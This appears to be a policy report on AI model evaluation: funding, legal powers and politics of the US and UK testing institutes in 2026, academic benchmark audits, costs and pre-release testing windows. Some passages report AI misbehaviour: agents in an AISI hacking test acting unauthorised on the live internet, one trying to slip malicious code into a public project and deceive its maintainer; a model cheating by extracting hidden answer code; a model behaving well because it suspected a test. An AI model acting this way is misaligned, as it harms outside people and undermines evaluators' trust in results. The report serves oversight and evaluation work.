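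The American centre does some of this too. It has published research on how models cheat in agent evaluations. In March 2026 it agreed to give the GSA, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, tools and advice for choosing benchmarks and interpreting the scores. Government institutes also use academic work. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 relied heavily on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The two governments could use the benchmark at short notice because academics had already built it.

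### Money and staff

DSIT (2025), the British ministry that funds AISI, planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that, through 2029/30. A flat budget buys less each year as prices rise, and the tests are getting harder to build.

Estimates of the US centre's budget vary. Associated Press reporting in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer puts it at about $15 million, and reports that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

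Congress gives the centre $10 million a year. Transformer's figure is higher because it adds half of a $10 million loan that the centre is spreading over two years. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) announced the loan, which was meant to help the centre grow, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute.

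The two comparisons with Britain also seem to use different years. At about $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is $80 million, or eight times $10 million, and £66 million is $88 million, or a little under six times $15 million. The $10 million figure better reflects what the centre can rely on, because the loan runs out.

The American centre's regular budget is very small for an agency with so many duties. Two trials a year like the novice trial would use more than a third of it.

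Members of Congress have tried to raise the centre's funding. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee worked on in June 2026, would allow $20 million, the most that House budget rules then permitted. A draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, would allow $100 million. Transformer doubts that money alone would be enough, because no company or federal agency has to listen to the centre.

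### What the institutes can legally demand

Neither the American nor the British institute can compel a company to hand over a model. The American institute relies on voluntary agreements. Under the first ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, it was to receive major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests or include every frontier company.

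A company that volunteers its model for testing may provide an early copy, a version without safeguards, and staff who can explain odd results, while one that hands over a model only because the law requires it may do the minimum. But when access is voluntary, a company can also stop cooperating when it expects a bad result, which is when an outside test would be most useful.

The European Commission is in a stronger position. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission can use these powers even if a company refuses to cooperate, but it still needs people who can run difficult tests well. The Act also gives it a firmer basis for examining models already on the European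 market than for examining them before release.

Britain may be moving the same way. In October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A month later the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British AI policy, including no statutory powers for model access, no independent checks on companies' safety claims and no power to stop dangerous development or deployment.

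### The American centre in 2026

In April, the White House removed Collin Burns as director of the American centre, then called CAISI, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company. Chris Fall replaced him.

In May the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements covered testing before and after release and joint research on security, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. The Commerce Department, which houses the centre, removed the section about them from its website that month without explanation.

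On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. It set up a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, which would determine whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model". It also set up a voluntary scheme in which companies would give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. This limits how much testing the government can do before that release. An earlier draft reportedly had 90 days.

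The order gave the lead on the benchmark to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-breaking. NIST, the centre's parent agency, was not among the bodies in charge of the benchmark, although it had a part in a separate scheme for companies to disclose their models. The Congressional Research Service noted that the plan could miss something if major developers declined to take part, the government defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short. The order also provided no new money.

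A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from unnamed sources, that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays that the centre could go on testing models and sharing results within government, and that some officials thought the order had given a new group work the centre was already doing.

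Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let the centre publish its findings where possible, because they helped researchers and companies outside government. He also pointed out that the centre's reports had exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

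The pause had two exceptions, both reports on Chinese models. On 17 July CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, which it judged probably the most capable model with public weights at the time of its release. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed six days later. An institute that publishes on foreign companies but not on its own country's can still produce accurate results, but readers get a lopsided picture, much as they do when a developer reports only its good scores.

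Fall resigned in July after about three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director. On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, wrote to the Commerce Department to ask why the centre had lost its leaders, removed its documents about the testing agreements and stopped publishing (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The letter describes Fall's departure as a resignation in one place and a removal by the White House in another.

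Khanna was also concerned about what the centre did publish, citing reporting that its latest assessments no longer covered whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party positions. The administration's own AI plan had told the centre to study this and, where appropriate, publish the results. The key findings the centre listed for GLM-5.2 are consistent with that reporting, since they cover general ability, hacking and safeguards but not censorship.

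CBS News reported that the White House finished its voluntary testing scheme in August but had not released it by 10 September. Outsiders could not tell what the companies had agreed to let the government test, or what would happen if a model did badly.

By early November the centre still had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, according to the ABC News version of the story. The sources were anonymous, and an informal arrangement may leave few records, so it is hard to know how much the arrangement changed the centre's work.

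### Britain's access depends on Washington too

In the autumn, AISI had trouble getting access to new models. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

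A senior US official defended the request to *Politico*, saying "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. One reasonable argument for the policy is that a model that is very good at hacking is valuable to an intelligence service, and a government might want to know what it can do before an ally finds out. But Britain had a larger and more experienced testing team, so delaying its work meant that the companies might release a model before anyone had found a serious flaw.

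On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the policy and that American companies could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither company nor the administration immediately commented. AISI's later work supports the report, at least for OpenAI. From 10 to 13 November, AISI ran its Zero Energy tests on a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released.

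AISI lost its access through no action of its own, and it did little to regain it. The British clause on inspecting AI companies appeared within about a week of the reported reversal. A legal power would help if a company refused to cooperate, but it would help less if the US government told the company to refuse, because the company would then have to disobey one of the two governments.

### Should government testers work in secret?

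Some secrecy is necessary. Good test questions about weapons are dangerous to publish, and a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals copy it. Public questions can also end up in a model's training data. The NSA can use knowledge of real attacks that it could never put in a public report.

There is also a case for working closely with the White House. With Mythos and Fable, the centre had tested the model but had little say in the decision. Supporters of the new arrangement told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both would help a staff that has no legal powers and $10 million a year.

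One objection to classified testing is that it removes any outside check. AISI disclosed the setup error when it published its Zero Energy results, so readers could discount the result accordingly. If the NSA made the same mistake on a classified benchmark, few people outside government would learn of it. Companies could not easily challenge a bad test, and academics could not study whether the scores predicted anything. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

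Political pressure could also distort an institute's findings. Critics of the White House arrangement fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that they have. But the White House had removed one director after four days, and its officials had stopped the centre from publishing, so staff had good reason to consider how officials would react to an unwelcome result. Officials could also exaggerate the risks of a model from a company they dislike.

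The Congressional Research Service warns that if federal agencies collect sensitive details of many companies' models in one place, foreign spies and criminals will have a reason to attack it.

The security argument justifies holding back test questions and attack methods, but not every assessment. AISI works with NCSC and still publishes success rates, costs and the main weaknesses of its tests, and the American centre helped to do the same for Kimi K3. The argument about influence may turn out to be right, but by November the White House had not announced any new money or authority for the centre. Congress could write the centre's duties into law, as the AI Security and Innovation Act would do. This would make it harder for a president to sideline or abolish the centre, though a president could still choose its leaders.

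### When the tester causes the harm

An evaluator can be independent of developers and still run unsafe tests. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. They found that AI agents in a hacking test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet (AISI, *Incident Report*).

AISI had been comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, an agent did something on the live internet that nobody had authorised. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions belonged to one long episode, so the count is a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere.

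In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that in several cases the outcome had depended on an alert human rather than any technical barrier.

The agents reached the internet without breaking out of their test environment, because AISI had given them access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters, which it could do because the companies trusted it as a testing partner. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. AISI also had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour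 of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July.

Private testers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models, also running without cyber safeguards, got into real computer systems because an outside evaluator had misconfigured its test environment. The danger comes from giving a capable model a hard task, weak restrictions and a connection to the outside world, whoever runs the test. Stronger powers to obtain models without safeguards would therefore require stricter containment rules.

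AISI reported the incident on 4 August, a week after finding it. The institute said it would restrict internet access, add live monitoring and check that its tasks could be solved as intended. It also began arranging for METR, which normally reviews developers, to review AISI.

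## What can academic researchers do with the access and compute they have?

Academic researchers rarely get to test an unreleased model, and most have little computing power. They can still study whether evaluations are valid, because much of that work needs only published papers, records of past test runs, or models that anyone can download. Questions that require many runs of a current frontier model are harder for them to answer.

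### What academics have found out about the tests

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks to see whether their makers had good grounds for claiming to measure abilities such as reasoning. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to cut these to 522. A team of 29 specialists then read those, kept 445, and answered a fixed list of questions about how each paper defined the ability, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

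Most papers (78%) defined what they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter took at least some questions from convenient sources, which can distort scores. For example, an exam taken without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it won't predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. Just over half offered any evidence of validity, and the reviewers counted even weak evidence, such as an author's suggestion that the design captured what users want.

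These percentages are approximate. Two people read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark can be sound even if its makers never justified it. The review covers conference papers, so we can't use it to judge the private tests that companies and governments use before a release.

Other academics check whether the software behind a benchmark works as intended. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) audited two public leaderboards for AI agents. One was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton-led project. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reported 21,730 agent runs for the project, at a cost of about $40,000.

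In one HAL test, an agent has to change flight reservations for a simulated customer. HAL ran the same models with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model tools and manage its steps. The general-purpose scaffold scored 13 percentage points lower than the one built for this test. But the grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose scaffold often closed its conversations in a way that didn't count. The grader scored only 51% of that scaffold's attempts, and HAL recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded all the attempts, the scaffold's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared.

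Some of that gain is less impressive than it looks, because an agent can pass many of the tasks without changing the database. On tasks that required a change, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. But in all 23 newly passed attempts on those tasks, the agent itself had made the required change, so HAL had marked successful attempts as failures.

Liu also found that HAL reported exactly double the true computing use in 70 of 134 runs. In 68% of the 2,334 public records for the airline test, HAL listed the grader's actions as the agent's. On the other leaderboard, a faulty check cut four sets of scores by 59 to 82 points without any error message.

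Liu found all this in a few days from public files, without running a model. HAL's maintainers confirmed the three errors in HAL and posted warnings within five weeks, but left the old numbers in place. Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 150 failed runs from five benchmarks and also found scoring errors often enough to matter, though the samples were small.

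Scores also vary when the software works properly. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 software problems in each of 12 set-ups. Within a set-up, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Most papers report only one run per problem, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be luck.

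### What it costs to repeat a benchmark

HAL uses a 50-problem version of the same coding benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports from HAL's records that one run costs a median of $163 and at most $1,600. A university group testing ten models five times each would pay $8,150 at the median price and $80,000 at the highest.

Five repeats are reasonable. Bjarnason and colleagues typically found a standard deviation between runs of about 1.5 points on 500 problems. On 50 problems, it should be about √10 times larger, or 4.7 points. If the group ran each model once, two models' scores would have to differ by about 13 points for the group to rule out chance with reasonable confidence. With five runs each, a difference of about 6 points would be enough.

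The actual cost might be lower, because these prices come from the cost records in which Liu found double counting. HAL had overstated costs by 36.5% across the runs Liu checked, and correcting for an error of that size would reduce $8,150 to about $6,000. But some recent models are expensive to run. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which reviews tests of agents that control robots, cites estimates of $12 per task for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $60 for Claude Opus 5. At those prices, the group's 2,500 attempts would cost $30,000 with Sonnet 5.5 or $150,000 with Opus 5, although a coding problem may need more or less computation than a robot task.

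Such costs change what researchers do. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) repeated only some of its tests because running every test three times would have taken an estimated 96 runs and $7,500.

Ndzomga suggests cutting costs by running only the problems that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This reduces the number of problems by 44–70% and mostly preserves the ranking of agents. It is much worse at predicting absolute scores, so it is better suited to leaderboards than to deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

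A few thousand dollars is a small part of the £200,000 that UK AISI offers per project, but many academics have no money for this. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs, the chips that run AI models, at a time. Of those surveyed, 85% had no budget for renting computing power. Grants are also getting harder to win. The US National Science Foundation funded 19% of proposals in fiscal year 2025, down from 26% a year earlier.

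### Models that change, disappear or stay closed to academics

Even a well-funded group may be unable to repeat its own study. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model with a different version under the same name without notice. OpenAI also removed a setting from two of its models, which broke several of the agents under test in HAL. A researcher who repeats a test and gets a different score may not know whether the model changed or the first result was luck.

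A model can also become unavailable during a study, as Claude Fable 5 did under the US export controls of June 2026. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, a post from that summer, recalled that the model had been up for "the day or so". Later versions became available, but researchers can't assume that results for one version apply to the next. Saved logs let researchers re-examine old runs, but not test a model on new questions. Liu, for example, could regrade runs of models from early 2025 because HAL had published its logs.

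Developers give some models, such as Mythos 5.1, only to approved partners. According to the post, the strongest models were not available to the public "at any price" in late June 2026. As far as its author knew, hardly any outside AI safety groups, a category that included academic laboratories, had them either.

Safeguards can hinder research even when a model is public. One researcher replied to the post that cyber safeguards had become "a huge issue" for work on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, and another pointed out that OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards. Two replies don't show how many academics have this problem. Academics who try to bypass safeguards without permission also risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats.

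### Why researchers build new benchmarks instead of maintaining old ones

Many of the faults that reviewers find would cost little to fix. Researchers can calculate a margin of error, for example, without buying computing power. Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders, an omission that a lack of computing power can't explain. Caban picked the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

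Career incentives probably explain some of it. A new benchmark gives its makers a conference paper and, if others adopt it, years of citations, while someone who repeats an old test and gets the same answer has much less to publish. Allen and Taufer add that universities often treat winning grants as a sign of good research, so academics who need promotion have reason to pursue what funders will pay for over what they think matters most. Their evidence is their own experience and a study of science faculty, and they don't discuss replication directly.

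HAL's history fits this explanation. In October 2025 its makers planned to maintain and improve it over the next two years. They archived its code in July 2026, and Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site explains that they have stopped adding new models so they can concentrate on measuring how reliable agents are. That is a good research question, and perhaps a better use of their time. But people still read the old leaderboard, and an outsider, rather than its makers, found the errors in it. Liu got a paper out of the audit, but a paper reporting that everything worked might have been harder to publish.

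### Receiving access and getting permission to use it

Developers and public bodies now offer academics free accounts, credits and computing time. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examines what happens between receiving such an award and using it. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, looked at 15 programmes on 19 September 2026 and kept the ten that offered academics frontier models or AI computing, published their terms and had a current or future application round. Frontier developers ran six of the ten, universities or a consortium ran three, and a US public agency ran one. AI models helped Lavinda code the terms on ten points in two passes, each done without access to the other's results.

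Lavinda expected to find many hidden requirements that only a university could meet, but found just three across all ten programmes. Nine of the ten stated who could apply, but six didn't state how long access would last, and seven didn't report whether recipients used it or what they achieved. Five or seven, depending on the coding pass, didn't specify who was accountable for how the team used the model.

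In eight or nine of the ten programmes, the terms didn't make clear that a researcher could start the intended work without further action by the university. This count includes doubtful cases, and the two passes gave the same answer for only five programmes. The count is therefore evidence that the terms are unclear, but it doesn't measure how many researchers were held up.

A developer awarded Lavinda's team a 25-seat workspace, but the university required staff to consult its IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data, and received an automated ticket. Nobody had replied after 18 days, or by the time Lavinda's paper came out. This is a single case, told by a participant. A wait of a few weeks would hardly affect a chemistry project, but it could use up much of the time in which a study of a new AI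 model is still topical.

Seats and credits also cover only ordinary use of a model. They don't by themselves let a researcher examine its internals or switch off its safeguards.

### What an evaluator needs to be independent

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators need more than access. They must be free to choose their methods and publish their conclusions without pressure from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. They must also be able to run and repeat tests, and they need an institution that can keep the work going. An academic with free credits may be completely free to design a test but unable to run it once the credits expire. None of the access programmes reviewed in the paper renewed automatically. HAL used credits from OpenAI and Google, two of the companies whose models it ranked.

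Adan and colleagues examined who holds these resources in practice by studying three joint tests by the network of government institutes now called NAAIMES. They made 29 records, one for each institute in each test, and coded who designed the tasks, who ran the models and who received credit.

The institutes that led a test always ran the models too. Singapore and the UK had leading roles in all three tests. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran models but didn't lead a test, and Kenya and Canada have no recorded runs. For the July 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform, and the scoring followed its framework. The automated graders disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili,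 but they didn't control the graders.

These records come from published reports, which may leave out some of what the smaller participants did. Seven of the 29 records list no role because the report on the first test named only its leaders. Canada may also have preferred to translate and analyse. But Canada is a rich country, so poverty alone doesn't explain who ran the models.

Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects, several of them academic, and rated only two as highly independent. One was by Sunbird AI in Uganda, which used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours on powerful chips. The other was by a South African university team, which used its own computers, some rented ones and volunteers. Projects that designed their own tests but ran them on a company's credits never rated above "partial", partly by definition, since the rating takes into account whether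 a team can repeat its tests. The two highly rated projects show that good evaluation can be cheap, but both teams were studying African languages with modest models, and neither reported access to the internals of an unreleased or proprietary model.

### Can open-weight models replace closed ones in research?

Open-weight models avoid several of these problems. A researcher who downloads one can examine its internals, retrain it and keep it indefinitely, so no company can withdraw it halfway through a study. If these models were close enough to the frontier, academics might not need special access to closed ones.

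Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general capability. Its earlier estimate was three months. The gap is wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months in October 2026, and UK AISI had estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

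These averages may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and estimates that open models are four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. This may be because developers of open models tune them more closely to public tests, or because the questions get into their training data.

The gap often doesn't matter for research on the tests themselves. A wrong answer key or a grader that fails to run is a fault whichever model takes the test. Bjarnason and colleagues used only open-weight models to show that one run isn't enough, and *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) supports their finding. It compared six pairings of a coding agent with an open-weight model. The average difference between two runs of the same pairing was larger than the difference between the best and worst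 pairings' average scores.

The size of an effect may differ from one model to another, even among open models. When Bjarnason and colleagues set the randomness in models' answers to zero, one model's success rate fell from 31.4% at its usual setting to 20.4%, while another's hardly changed. A researcher therefore can't assume that a figure measured on either model applies to Claude or GPT.

Open models are least useful for questions about abilities that only the strongest models have. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at UK AISI's Zero Energy range. A researcher whose best model also always failed could have checked the test's software, but couldn't have learned whether success on the test predicted success against real networks. Similarly, if no open model gets a high biology score, researchers can't use open models to test whether such a score means that a model can help a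 novice.

Researchers also need the closed model itself to measure how often it recognises that it is being tested, or how well its developer's filters work. They can develop a method for detecting this recognition using an open model, whose internals they can see, but someone with white-box access to the closed model has to check that the method works there too.

Not every academic can run the best open models, either. Bjarnason and colleagues ran two 32-billion-parameter models on their own systems and used a third, 123-billion-parameter model through its developer's hosted service. Hosting problems limited even the British and American institutes' tests of Kimi K3. A group with four GPUs will often have to choose between a small model it can inspect and a large one it can only query.

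### Could other evaluators do this research instead?

A funder might reasonably conclude that METR, Apollo Research or UK AISI, rather than academics, should do the foundational work. Academics can be slow. The review that Bean and colleagues published in November 2025 included no papers from after 2024. Most university groups also lack the classified knowledge that helps in testing for weapons risks. The novice trial, which is among the best validity studies so far, came from a non-profit.

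Independent evaluators already do research on evaluation methods, sometimes with academics. Researchers from Princeton, UK AISI and Apollo Research helped write *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), which explains how reading the record of an agent's actions can reveal that the agent looked up the answers or failed because of a broken tool. Bean and colleagues also had a co-author at UK AISI.

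The complaint about speed is only partly right. Liu's audit took days, and a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University was ready when the two governments needed to test Kimi K3 quickly. Slower work can also stay useful. If a study finds that a benchmark doesn't clearly define what it measures, that finding still applies when the next model comes out. The complaint about hazard expertise is stronger for biological and nuclear weapons than for hacking, where university researchers can build useful tests without secret information. For weapons, academics would probably need to work with a government institute.

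Universities have measurement specialists whom small evaluators would struggle to hire. Psychologists worked out much of the theory of construct validity because they, like AI evaluators, had to test things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. Bean and colleagues used 29 reviewers and matched them to papers by expertise. A university can also pay someone to work on a question for several years without a release to prepare for, though the short time HAL lasted suggests that such work depends on funding and career rewards.

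Open peer review is useful but misses some errors. A leading machine-learning conference accepted the HAL paper for 2026, and the errors in the leaderboard became known only that September. Referees rarely have time to decrypt thousands of logs and rerun a grader. Liu was able to do this because HAL's makers had published their code and records. An evaluator working under a confidentiality agreement with a developer may not be free to publish theirs.

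## What can be tested in the days or weeks before release?

The pre-deployment window, from an outside evaluator's first access to a finished or nearly finished model until its release, usually lasts between a few days and three weeks. Academics, by contrast, can spend months on a question about testing. Outside evaluators have time to run existing tests, and have found serious problems that way, but they rarely have time to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

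### How long evaluators get

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, UK AISI received a version of the model on 22 September, and both AISI and Apollo Research sent back findings "on fairly short notice". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) gives the time as less than a week in one place and one week in another. The testing itself probably took less than a week, because AISI had to write up its results before the launch.

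The table below lists this case and others with published details. Many of the figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, who used an AI model to search system cards and evaluators' reports and spot-checked the results. The table also includes Claude Mythos 5.1, which AISI reportedly did not get before release (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

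| Model and release date | Evaluator | Documented time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | miclchen |
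| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Length not stated; first version arrived 12 days before release | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | No access before release | ITPro |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
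| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or 3 weeks (METR's) | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work; access began 4 weeks before release | miclchen; METR |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | UK AISI | 4 days on the Zero Energy range; total access not stated | AISI's Zero Energy report |

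Companies often don't publish how long evaluators had, so these cases may not be typical. The figures also mix days of access with days of work.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI suggests a longer period. Signing is voluntary, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but companies that sign must give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The Code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives "at least 20 business days", or four weeks, as an example of what is appropriate for most systemic risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, although Charnock and colleagues describe it as a requirement. The time needed might be shorter if the test is familiar or longer if it is new.

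Charnock and colleagues call one to three weeks a short window and 20 business days or more a long one. Among the windows of known length in the table, only GPT-5's could have met the EU figure of 20 business days. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the launch on 7 August, but delivered preliminary results by 1 August. Executive Order 14409 allows the US government 30 days, about as long as the EU's four weeks.

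### What evaluators do with the time

Evaluators first have to connect the model to their own software and then debug the set-up. Debugging can be hard even for a developer testing its own model. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, it left out three because of "infrastructural and timing constraints".

Evaluators next try to elicit the model's best performance. They then repeat the tests, read records of what the model did, and write a report. In 2024, AISI estimated that its lightest automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Its software has probably become faster since, but the three working days it had with Opus 4.6 still left little time to redo any of this work.

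A short testing window mainly cuts the work between connecting the model and writing the report, because those two steps take about the same time however long the window is. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build custom tools around the model or rerun failed tests.

Suppose an old model passes 50% of a set of tasks and a new one could pass 60%. If a faulty tool ruins 30% of the new model's attempts, the new model will score only 0.7 × 60% = 42% and look weaker than the old one. An evaluator with another week might find the fault. Adding more tasks would not help, because the tool would fail on those too.

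Skipping the human review can lead to errors in either direction. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when it counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when it left out those attempts.

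METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of others, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This judgement was reasonable, but it relied mostly on evidence from outside METR's own test.

Short tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. In its week with Opus 4.6, CAISI ran hundreds of hacking challenges and had experts use the model on real tasks. It found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source and closed-source software, so a week was enough to show that the model could help find them. If the experts had found nothing, they could not have known whether the model lacked the ability or they had used it badly.

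Apollo ran into this problem when it looked for misalignment in the same model. It found no egregious cases, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, so its good behaviour was weak evidence about how it would act outside tests. Apollo expected that designing better experiments would take a long time, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

### How many tasks are enough?

If a model passes 50 of 100 independent tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 40% to 60%.

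Detecting a difference between two models takes more tasks, because both scores are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks per model is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so an evaluator should plan for about 390 tasks per model. With only 100, the chance of detecting the rise is about 30%, so an evaluator who found no significant difference would learn very little.

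Giving two models the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed to compare them, since a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, about half as many tasks are needed. Running the same 100 tasks four times is less useful than running 400 different ones. Repeats reduce the effect of luck on the results, but they don't show how the model would handle other tasks.

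A computer can run 390 short questions in an afternoon, but tests of agents take much longer. For example, GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range took almost two days. Evaluators with enough computing power can run many copies at once, but if they discover a mistake only after the first batch finishes, they lose the time it took.

### Why a human study doesn't fit

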